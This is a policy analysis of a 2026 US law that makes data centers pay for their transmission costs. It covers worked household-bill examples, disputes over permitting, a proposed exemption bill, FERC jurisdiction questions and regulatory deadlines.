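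ACEG's *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 2* (2026), published before the senators introduced BAAJA, expected large-load tariffs to remain the main way of turning companies' promises into enforceable contracts. That is probably still true because, although FERC can decide what a data center owes for transmission, the state tariff usually sets the length of its contract and its minimum payment.

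### What the transmission rule could do to a household bill

Evergreen Action claims that data centers would pay more than the costs they create, and that the extra money would lower other people's bills. A transmission rule can produce that result if it charges a data center for both the upgrades it needs and a share of the existing network.

Suppose $200 million of the example utility's $1 billion in yearly fixed costs is for transmission. The data center's new substation and lines cost $1 billion, or $100 million a year. Counting only transmission, the household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year is affected as follows.

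| How the utility charges for transmission | Data center pays per year | Household's yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Pools all costs and charges everyone the same rate | $45 million | +$28 |
| Charges the data center for its own upgrades only | $100 million | $0 |
| Charges the data center for its upgrades and an average share of the old network | $130 million | −$15 |

Goggin and colleagues call BAAJA "a major shift in the current paradigm" for transmission pricing, and write that utilities would have to use the extra money to reduce other customers' transmission charges. Their description fits the last row better than the second row, where no money is left over to share. FERC's rule will determine the size of the extra charge.

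The data center also needs its $1.5 billion power plant. If the state lets the utility spread that cost across its customers, the household saves $11 instead of $15, the same as under the GRID Savings Act. If the state makes the data center pay for the plant as well, the household still saves at least $15.

The state's decision matters much more if the data center leaves, because the household could again owe $75 a year for the abandoned plant. Evergreen Action writes that the law "keeps families from getting stuck with the bill" when a data center closes or never opens. That is a fair description for transmission, but it is true for power plants only where the state has acted.

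### The $55 billion estimate

Goggin and colleagues estimate that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers under the law, $35 billion more than data centers might pay under current policy. According to Edwards, Heinrich's office used the estimate to promote the bill and said the estimate covered the next decade.

Data centers would pay the extra $35 billion in place of other customers, so the grid's total cost would not fall. Over ten years, the shift averages $3.5 billion a year. Americans buy roughly 4 trillion kilowatt-hours annually, so if utilities spread the $3.5 billion evenly over those sales, other customers would save a little under a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. The example household would save about $9 a year.

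The saving would be larger near big clusters of data centers and close to zero where there are none. It would probably start small and grow as companies build. It is still modest compared with the effect of data centers on capacity prices in PJM, which costs the same household about $111 a year, based on the market monitor's figures. BAAJA's cost rules do not require data centers to cover that cost.

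The estimate depends most on its assumptions about how many data centers companies will build and which costs FERC will assign to them. If only half the expected demand arrived and payments fell in proportion, the extra money would be $17.5 billion. Ratepayers would not necessarily be worse off, because utilities might also build fewer lines. In the example, the data center's payment for its own upgrades could range from $20 million to $100 million a year, depending on whether FERC assigns it the network lines.

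The comparison with current policy is uncertain too. FERC had already told regional grid operators in June to justify or change their rules for connecting large customers, and states were quickly adopting large-load tariffs. If those efforts would have raised data centers' transmission payments anyway, less than $35 billion of the increase would be due to BAAJA.

The estimate covers only the change in federal transmission pricing, so it excludes any money states might collect under the Ratepayer Protection Floor. Grid Strategies published it on November 2, more than two weeks before the Senate passed the bill. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, supported the work. The figure is useful as a rough indication of size, but not as a forecast of what any household will save.

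### How the law compares with the two bills that failed

BAAJA's approach to transmission is similar to that of Heinrich's GRID Savings Act, and it covers similar customers to the Ratepayer Protection Act. The table compares BAAJA with Heinrich's bill and the House-passed version of the Ratepayer Protection Act.

| | Ratepayer Protection Act | GRID Savings Act | BAAJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate | Blocked in the Senate | Became law on December 3, 2026 |
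| Who decides | State regulators, which may decline | FERC, which must issue a rule | FERC for transmission, largely the states for other costs |
| Customers | Data centers of 100 MW or more at one site or campus | Nonresidential customers of 150 MW or more behind one connection point | Eligible computing facilities, including cryptocurrency mines |
| Transmission | Full incremental cost, if the state adopts the standard | Certain connection costs, plus up-front payment for network upgrades | All transmission costs assigned to the customer |
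| New power plants | Full incremental cost, if the state adopts the standard | Not covered | Outside the transmission rule |
| Local distribution | Full incremental cost, if the state adopts the standard | Not covered | Outside the transmission rule |
| Financial security | Before an upgrade, if the state adopts the standard | Required | Before construction or an upgrade |
| Customer leaves early | Still owes the cost, if the state adopts the standard | Guarantee continues after the facility closes | May still owe assigned grid costs |
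| Reporting | None | Estimated and final connection costs | Separate figures for electricity sold to data centers |

For transmission, BAAJA gave Senate Democrats most of what they had said they wanted in September, when Schumer called for a law requiring data centers to cover their costs. For power plants, it may protect households little more than the Ratepayer Protection Act would have. The plant in the example accounts for $1.5 billion of the $2.5 billion in upgrades, so the law's weaker provisions apply to most of the cost.

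The Democrats' decision to block the earlier bill looks better in hindsight because a stronger rule followed within weeks, but that does not show the block was necessary. The four senators had already introduced BAAJA when the Senate voted on September 30, and the two measures did not conflict. Congress could have passed the weaker bill in September and the stronger one in November, though it might have felt less pressure to pass the second.

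The lawsuits that Davidson thought possible in July could also come sooner under BAAJA, because companies can challenge FERC's final rule without waiting for a state to act. Their easiest argument would be that FERC assigned them costs they did not cause. It would be harder to argue that FERC should have treated them like other large customers, because Congress itself decided to treat them differently.

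### The case against faster permits

Opponents of BAAJA thought Congress had given up too much in exchange for making data centers pay, though they mostly did not object to the payments themselves. Inquisitr reported that the law cuts the time for suing over an energy project from five years to 150 days. The law also changes permitting requirements under four environmental statutes, including the National Historic Preservation Act, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026).

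Kircher and Cha (2026) argued in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* that the bill would speed up data center construction without making energy affordable. Kevin Kircher is an engineer at Purdue University, and Mijin Cha studies environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They wrote that the bill would lower the cost of connecting data centers to the grid and to the gas pipelines that supply their on-site generators. They also wrote that it would give neighbors fewer chances to comment on where data centers go and do nothing about the centers' noise, air pollution or water use.

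Their most specific objection concerns gas bills. Section 2107, which contains the data center cost rules, covers only electricity, so a gas utility could extend a pipeline to a data center and spread the cost over everyone who heats with gas. Data centers could also push up the wholesale price of gas. If a household burns 60,000 cubic feet a year and data center demand raises the price by 50 cents per thousand cubic feet, its annual gas bill would rise by $30. That is more than three times the average saving implied by the Grid Strategies estimate, and it excludes the effect of higher gas prices on electricity prices.

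The Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation opposed the limits on lawsuits and the changes to the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to assess a project's effects and hear from the public before approving it. Edwards' report quotes the Sierra Club's director, Loren Blackford, as saying the bill "furthers the buildout of fossil fuels" and takes power away from communities and Tribes. It also quotes Allie Rosenbluth of Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, calling the bill a "massive giveaway to the data center industry".

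Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, supported changing the permitting system but voted against the bill. She said it ignored Tribes' views and changed the historic preservation law in ways that Tribes across the country do not support. Her objection did not concern electricity prices or the cost rules.

Lavelle reported that other critics feared the law would protect Trump administration decisions on federal land use from later reversal. Kircher and Cha were similarly concerned that the executive branch could use the law to give data centers lasting environmental exemptions that a later president could find difficult to undo.

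### The case that new supply will lower prices

Supporters replied that slow permits cause the shortages that raise prices. Todd Snitchler, who heads the Electric Power Supply Association, told Newsweek that the law would help companies build pipelines, power plants and transmission lines where people need them. The association's members own power plants that compete in regional markets, so they stand to gain from faster permits, though more competition could also lower the prices they receive.

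Evidence from PJM supports part of this argument, since Lahvis and colleagues listed slow permitting among the causes of the region's tight market. But faster permits would not fix the other causes they named, such as scarce equipment. Nor could they lower capacity prices until after May 2029, because past auctions have already set prices through that month.

In a different argument aimed at other environmentalists, Evergreen Action says that data centers turn to gas because the grid cannot bring them enough clean power. A gas pipeline needs approval only from FERC, while a long transmission line has needed approval from every state it crosses. The group says transmission permits can take up to 17 years, compared with under three for pipelines. It writes that the country needs about 5,000 miles of new high-voltage lines a year to clean up its power supply but built only about 300 in 2024.

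Comparing 17 years with three exaggerates the gap, because 17 is a worst case for transmission lines and three is a more typical figure for pipelines. Still, if pipelines already get through the process fairly quickly, a law that speeds up both should help transmission more. BAAJA also expands federal authority over interstate lines, which directly addresses the state-by-state approvals.

Evergreen Action adds that developers have proposed about 90 gigawatts of gas plants on data center sites, and expects fewer of them if the grid can supply clean power. Many of those proposals may never go ahead regardless of the grid, just as most of the requests once in AEP Ohio's queue did not.

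The cost rules could work against this hope. In the example, a data center that pays for its upgrades and a share of the old network owes $130 million a year for transmission instead of $45 million, or about $24 more per megawatt-hour. A company facing that charge has a stronger reason to build its own gas plant, and BAAJA also makes the pipeline connection easier. Households would avoid the cost of the company's grid upgrades, but would lose its contribution to the existing network and might pay more for gas.

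Which effect is larger depends partly on timing. A company that wants to open a data center in two years cannot wait ten years for a transmission line, even if the line would once have taken 17. Faster permits are therefore more likely to help gas projects and data centers in the next few years. The benefits that Evergreen Action expects would come later, when new lines are in service.

They also depend on the administration that issues the permits. Many Democrats voted for the law to get wind and solar projects built, but many of those projects still need approval from federal officials who dislike them. The day after the House vote, DiGangi (2026) reported in *Permitting bill heads to Trump's desk as Democrats eye additional reforms* that Josh Harder, a California Democrat, had warned that the administration would "pay a very high price" if it continued what he called a political vendetta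 against wind and solar.

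## What regulators must now decide, and the proposed exemption

On December 3, the day President Trump signed BAAJA and it took effect, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, won the Senate's unanimous consent for S. 5848, which would amend the law to exempt some data centers from the new grid charges. Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, reported that House leaders had scheduled the bill for the following week, probably December 8. The House had not voted by December 7, when more than 180 environmental, health, Indigenous and other groups urged Congress to reject the bill, according to a Food & Water Watch statement carried by Targeted News Service.

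House leaders chose to bring up S. 5848 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. BAAJA received 249 votes, 59% of those cast, and would have needed 284 to pass under that procedure. If S. 5848 falls short, leaders can bring it back under ordinary rules, which require only a simple majority.

The bill also contains provisions unrelated to electricity rates. It would let FERC require transmission line developers to restore the land they disturb and change which federally funded projects need a historic preservation review. Food & Water Watch complained that supporters were presenting the bill as an advance for Indigenous rights, although many Indigenous groups oppose it.

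### What the exemption might cover

Earthjustice, an environmental law group, describes the exemption as covering facilities and equipment "primarily used for internet access, information services" and some kinds of internet voice calls. In the analysis Johnson quotes, the group warns that this could include cloud services such as Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, the data centers that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and SpaceX's Starlink.

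Bloomberg's Ari Natter, whom Johnson also quotes, describes a narrower group of data centers, those that mainly supply internet, cable, phone or similar communications services. The bill started out as a final technical amendment to BAAJA, which is consistent with this narrower purpose. Telephone and cable companies also run data centers, and a law aimed at AI could have covered them by accident.

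The two accounts differ mainly over the words "information services". Since 1996, federal communications law has used that term for services that store, process or retrieve information over a telecommunications network. Cloud storage and chatbots both fit that description. If FERC adopts this definition, it will have trouble avoiding Earthjustice's reading.

The exemption lists internet access separately from information services, and courts usually try to give each item in a list its own meaning, so they may read "information service" to cover more than internet access. The drafter might well have included the phrase just to protect internet providers, because a federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that home broadband is an information service.

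The best argument for reading the exemption narrowly is that BAAJA applies to AI data centers and software-service facilities by name. Exempting all cloud and AI services would undo most of that coverage, and courts are reluctant to assume that Congress made so large a change through a technical amendment. Courts would have little else to guide them, since Earthjustice (2026) pointed out in November that BAAJA had no hearings or committee reports to clarify its ambiguities. One sentence excluding cloud computing and AI from the exemption would settle the matter, but the procedure House leaders chose does not let members add it on the floor.

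### How FERC might classify a mixed campus

Suppose the 500-megawatt data center in the earlier example uses 200 megawatts to train AI models, 240 to run finished models for users (inference), and 60 for equipment that carries an internet provider's traffic. Its new substation and lines still cost $100 million a year. A covered facility pays for its share of the new substation and lines plus an average share of the old network, while an exempt one pays the same transmission rate as everyone else.

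| Reading of the exemption | FERC classifies the whole campus | FERC classifies each use separately |
|---|---|---|
| Communications only | All covered: campus pays $130 million a year, household saves $15 | Communications exempt: campus pays $118 million, household saves $9 |
| Cloud and AI services too | All exempt: campus pays $45 million, household pays $28 more | Only training covered: campus pays $76 million, household pays $12 more |

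If FERC adopted the broad reading and treated the campus as one facility, the whole campus would be exempt from the charge, including the 200 megawatts used for training, because inference and communications together use 60% of the power. The operator would save $85 million a year.

FERC would also have to decide how to measure a facility's primary use. Electricity use is the obvious measure, but an operator can use the same chips to answer users' questions during the day and train models at night. A campus might train models for its first two years and then switch to serving customers. If FERC classified it only once, before construction, the operator could describe its plans in whatever way avoided the charge. Annual checks would be more accurate, but the campus could then move in and out of the exemption while the lines built for it took 40 years to pay off.

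FERC could avoid some of this by metering and charging for each use separately, if the law lets it treat part of a building as a facility. An exempt data center would probably still have to follow its state's rules, so Oregon or Ohio could charge it under a large-load tariff. Households in states without such rules would be the most exposed to the costs of exempt data centers.

### FERC's large-load proceeding

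FERC had been working on large-customer connections for more than a year before Trump signed BAAJA. Latitude Media reported that in October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed it to speed up connections for large customers that agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power. He wanted the same for data centers that share a site with a power plant, if they could both cut their use and supply power on request.

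On June 18, 2026, FERC's commissioners voted unanimously to order the regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or rework them. FERC did not write the national rule that Wright wanted, but it put the operators on a "short leash", according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

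Latitude Media expected these orders to work much faster than a rule. The orders also let each region keep an approach that suits its own market. But they did not apply to utilities in much of the Southeast and West, which run their own networks outside any regional operator.

In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's own plan for large customers. One part of it would have let PJM cut power to those that had not brought matching new generation. As Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, FERC said this part intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory.

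The decision matters for household bills because the rejected plan could have eased capacity prices, which BAAJA does not address. FERC's objection makes it harder for PJM to require data centers to bring their own supply or stop drawing power during a shortage, though a state might still require this.

*Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) reports that five grid operators had answered the June orders with their own proposals by mid-November. PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large customers together in a one-year review. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that other operators focused on flexible use, clearer information about costs, and rules for customers that bring their own capacity. FERC's response to the rules on bringing capacity will show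 how far its October objection extends.

### May FERC regulate how a retail customer connects?

Wright argued that large customers connecting to interstate transmission lines are "squarely within the Commission's jurisdiction". The case for this view is that FERC already regulates those lines, and that a 500-megawatt customer affects power flows and the cost of keeping power reliable across several states. Such a customer can affect the network as much as a new power plant, and FERC has set the terms for connecting power plants for two decades.

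The case against federal control is that a data center is a retail customer, and states have always overseen how such customers connect to the grid. If size alone brought a customer under federal control, FERC could also claim authority over steel mills and refineries, and states could lose much of their say over how fast their utilities must grow.

Members of Congress who wanted a larger federal role avoided conceding that FERC lacked the authority. Tonko's Power for the People Act, as introduced, contains a finding that FERC can already require queues for data centers. The stated purpose of Heinrich's GRID Savings Act is to "clarify" FERC's jurisdiction. This wording is prudent because a failed bill to grant FERC new authority could help opponents argue in court that it lacked that authority.

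The Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *New York v. FERC* supports part of each argument. The Court agreed that FERC could regulate transmission for retail customers who buy their power and its delivery separately. It also upheld FERC's decision to let states regulate transmission when a utility sells both together at one price, as most utilities in the Southeast do. The Court did not decide whether FERC could have regulated that transmission too.

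BAAJA gives FERC stronger legal authority to set what data centers pay for transmission, because Congress has now told it to do so. That authority is narrower than the power to decide whether a data center may connect, how soon, and who loses electricity first in a shortage. FERC's October decision suggests that it still sees some of those choices as the states' to make. A company or state that opposes the new rule could argue that FERC had gone beyond setting a charge and made one of those choices itself.

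### The deadlines

BAAJA gives FERC 90 days from Trump's signature to propose its transmission rule, or until about March 3, 2027. FERC will then take comments and write a final version, and utilities will have to set rates based on it. Households are therefore unlikely to see any effect before late 2027.

| Date | Decision or change |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Virginia's new class for large customers takes effect |
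| February 2027 | PJM expects to finish its new demand forecast |
| About March 3, 2027 | FERC's proposed rule under BAAJA is due |
| 2027 | Dominion proposes a new way to divide power plant costs in Virginia |

FERC will be judging the grid operators' November proposals while it drafts its own rule. If it approves a region's method for charging data centers in January and proposes a different one in March, the region may have to start again.

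Earthjustice (2026), which opposes the law, wrote the day after the House vote that its lawyers would try to secure the law's benefits and fight its harmful provisions.

### Assigning a shared line to one customer

FERC has long opposed charging one customer directly for lines that form part of a wider network, so the new rule may require it to change that policy. Charging a group of customers is easier than charging just one. If four data centers of 500, 300, 150 and 50 megawatts together need $800 million of lines, FERC could split the cost in proportion to their size and charge them $400 million, $240 million, $120 million and $40 million.

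The division of costs becomes unfair if the largest customer drops out and the other three still need the lines. Their shares double, and the higher cost may drive another away, which raises the cost again for the last two. Power plant developers have had this problem for years. FERC could require each data center to post enough security to cover its share before construction starts, so that a customer that leaves pays for the harm to the others.

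PJM's plan to study power plants and customers together raises a related difficulty. A single new line might carry power from a new gas plant to a new data center. Both need it, and existing customers may benefit too. FERC would have to decide how much the plant, the data center and existing customers should each pay.

Regional transmission lines need a rule that works across utilities. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Peskoe and Martin, 2025) explains that FERC divides the cost of these lines among the region's utilities, and state regulators then divide each utility's share among its customers. Suppose a line built mainly for one data center costs $100 million a year, and the data center's utility is assigned 30% of that cost. Its state regulator can make the data center pay the $30 million, but the other utilities' customers still owe $70 million. Only FERC can prevent this, by assigning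 the cost to the data center before dividing the rest among the utilities.

### Data centers beside power plants

In December 2025, FERC issued an order on data centers that draw directly on a neighboring power plant. It required PJM to offer options based on how much grid power the customer contracts to take. FERC's BAAJA rule will have to fit with that order.

Suppose the 500-megawatt data center draws four fifths of its power from the plant next door and contracts for only 100 megawatts from the grid. If its share of the old network's costs is based on all the power it uses, it owes $30 million a year, and the example household saves $15 a year on those costs. If its share is based only on the power it takes from the grid, it owes about $7 million, and the household saves $3.

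The lower charge is reasonable if the data center never takes more than 100 megawatts from the grid. It is too low if the data center expects the grid to supply all its power when the plant breaks down, because the utility must then keep enough lines and spare plants ready for all 500 megawatts. FERC could let the customer choose, as long as equipment at the site automatically kept the data center's draw from the grid within the agreed limit.

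That would not replace the power the plant used to sell to others. If an existing plant starts serving only the data center, the region loses the plant's capacity, and the price can rise even though the data center barely uses the grid. A new plant avoids this problem. But in *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab* (2026), a letter published by the New York Public Interest Research Group, 185 organizations warned that BAAJA's terms for on-site power would make gas more profitable for data centers. They said developers are planning more than 189 gigawatts of gas generation specifically for data centers, up from about 4 in early 2024.

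### Contracts that data centers have already signed

Much of the demand in the forecasts comes from data centers that already have contracts. If FERC applies its rule only to customers that sign after the rule takes effect, it will leave out demand such as the 12,219 megawatts AEP Ohio put under contract before its own tariff began. If FERC applies the rule to all customers, companies will object that they chose their sites based on the old prices.

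FERC could reasonably treat the two parts of the charge differently. Transmission rates change regularly, so an existing data center has little reason to expect its share of the old network to stay the same. Charging it for upgrades finished years ago is harder to justify, because the company can no longer avoid the cost by building somewhere else.

Fixed-price contracts create another problem. If the example data center pays $45 million a year for transmission under its contract and FERC assigns it $130 million, the utility is $85 million short each year. BAAJA appears to prevent the utility from charging households the difference, so its shareholders would have to cover it. Even utilities that favor strict rules for new customers are therefore likely to argue for exempting old contracts.

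Confidential terms make the size of this problem hard to judge. Peskoe and Martin describe a 2025 case in which Entergy Louisiana proposed adding $3 billion of gas plants and transmission, built for a Meta data center, to its rate base. Entergy said a secret agreement with Meta would cover some of the cost and did not need the regulator's approval. Other customers could not tell from this how much of the $3 billion they might owe.

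### What is left to the states

State regulators still have to decide who pays for power plants and local lines, which made up most of the cost in the earlier example. Some have barely begun; the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) was meant to find out how other states handle equipment built for large customers that never arrive. Legislators in California have more time. The California State Assembly's *AI's Energy Impacts* (2026), a paper for a January hearing, found that data centers had not yet raised rates there, but that the state's methods for dividing costs were not designed for such large and uncertain customers.

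States must also decide how to pass the extra money from FERC's rule on to other customers. A rider that adjusts bills each year would do this sooner than the next full rate review.

### Figures that would show whether costs are still shifting

Comparing what data centers pay with what it costs to serve them is a better test of whether the law is working than household rates alone, which also rise with fuel prices, storms and wildfire spending. Suppose a utility's new lines for data centers cost $100 million a year and the data centers pay $60 million for transmission. Other customers are then covering at least $40 million, or $20 a year for the example household, regardless of other changes to their bills.

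Large utilities report their transmission spending to FERC each year, but those reports do not show which lines the utilities built for data centers. BAAJA's new sales reports may not show what data centers paid, either. Regulators could fill both gaps by publishing combined totals for each utility's data centers, which would keep individual contracts private where a utility serves several.

Utilities' cost studies also cover power plants and local lines, and they come out whenever rates are reviewed. A study might find that data centers pay 90% of their cost and other customers pay the rest. The result depends heavily on the method. Under Oregon's growth formula, data centers could owe eight times as much for a new plant as under the ordinary formula, so the same payments could cover their full cost under one method and fall far short under the other. Regulators should ask utilities for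 results under both methods.

Costs can also shift to other customers without appearing on their bills until a data center closes. The amount at risk is the unrecovered cost of the equipment minus the money the utility could collect if the data center left. If $2.2 billion is still unrecovered and the exit fee and collateral come to $1.5 billion, other customers are exposed to $700 million. Few utilities publish enough data to calculate this.

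The market monitor's estimates remain the best guide to capacity prices in PJM. They will be of little use in judging BAAJA, which does not cover those prices. Lower prices in later auctions would show that supply was catching up with demand only if PJM also met its reliability target, because a cap can hold prices down during a shortage.

Warner has proposed collecting more information from the companies. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026) would require data center operators to report their electricity and water use, and would end a tax break that lets them deduct the cost of AI data centers sooner. If S. 5848 becomes law, regulators will also need to know how many megawatts operators claim as exempt, to tell whether the exemption covers a few telephone buildings or most cloud computing.
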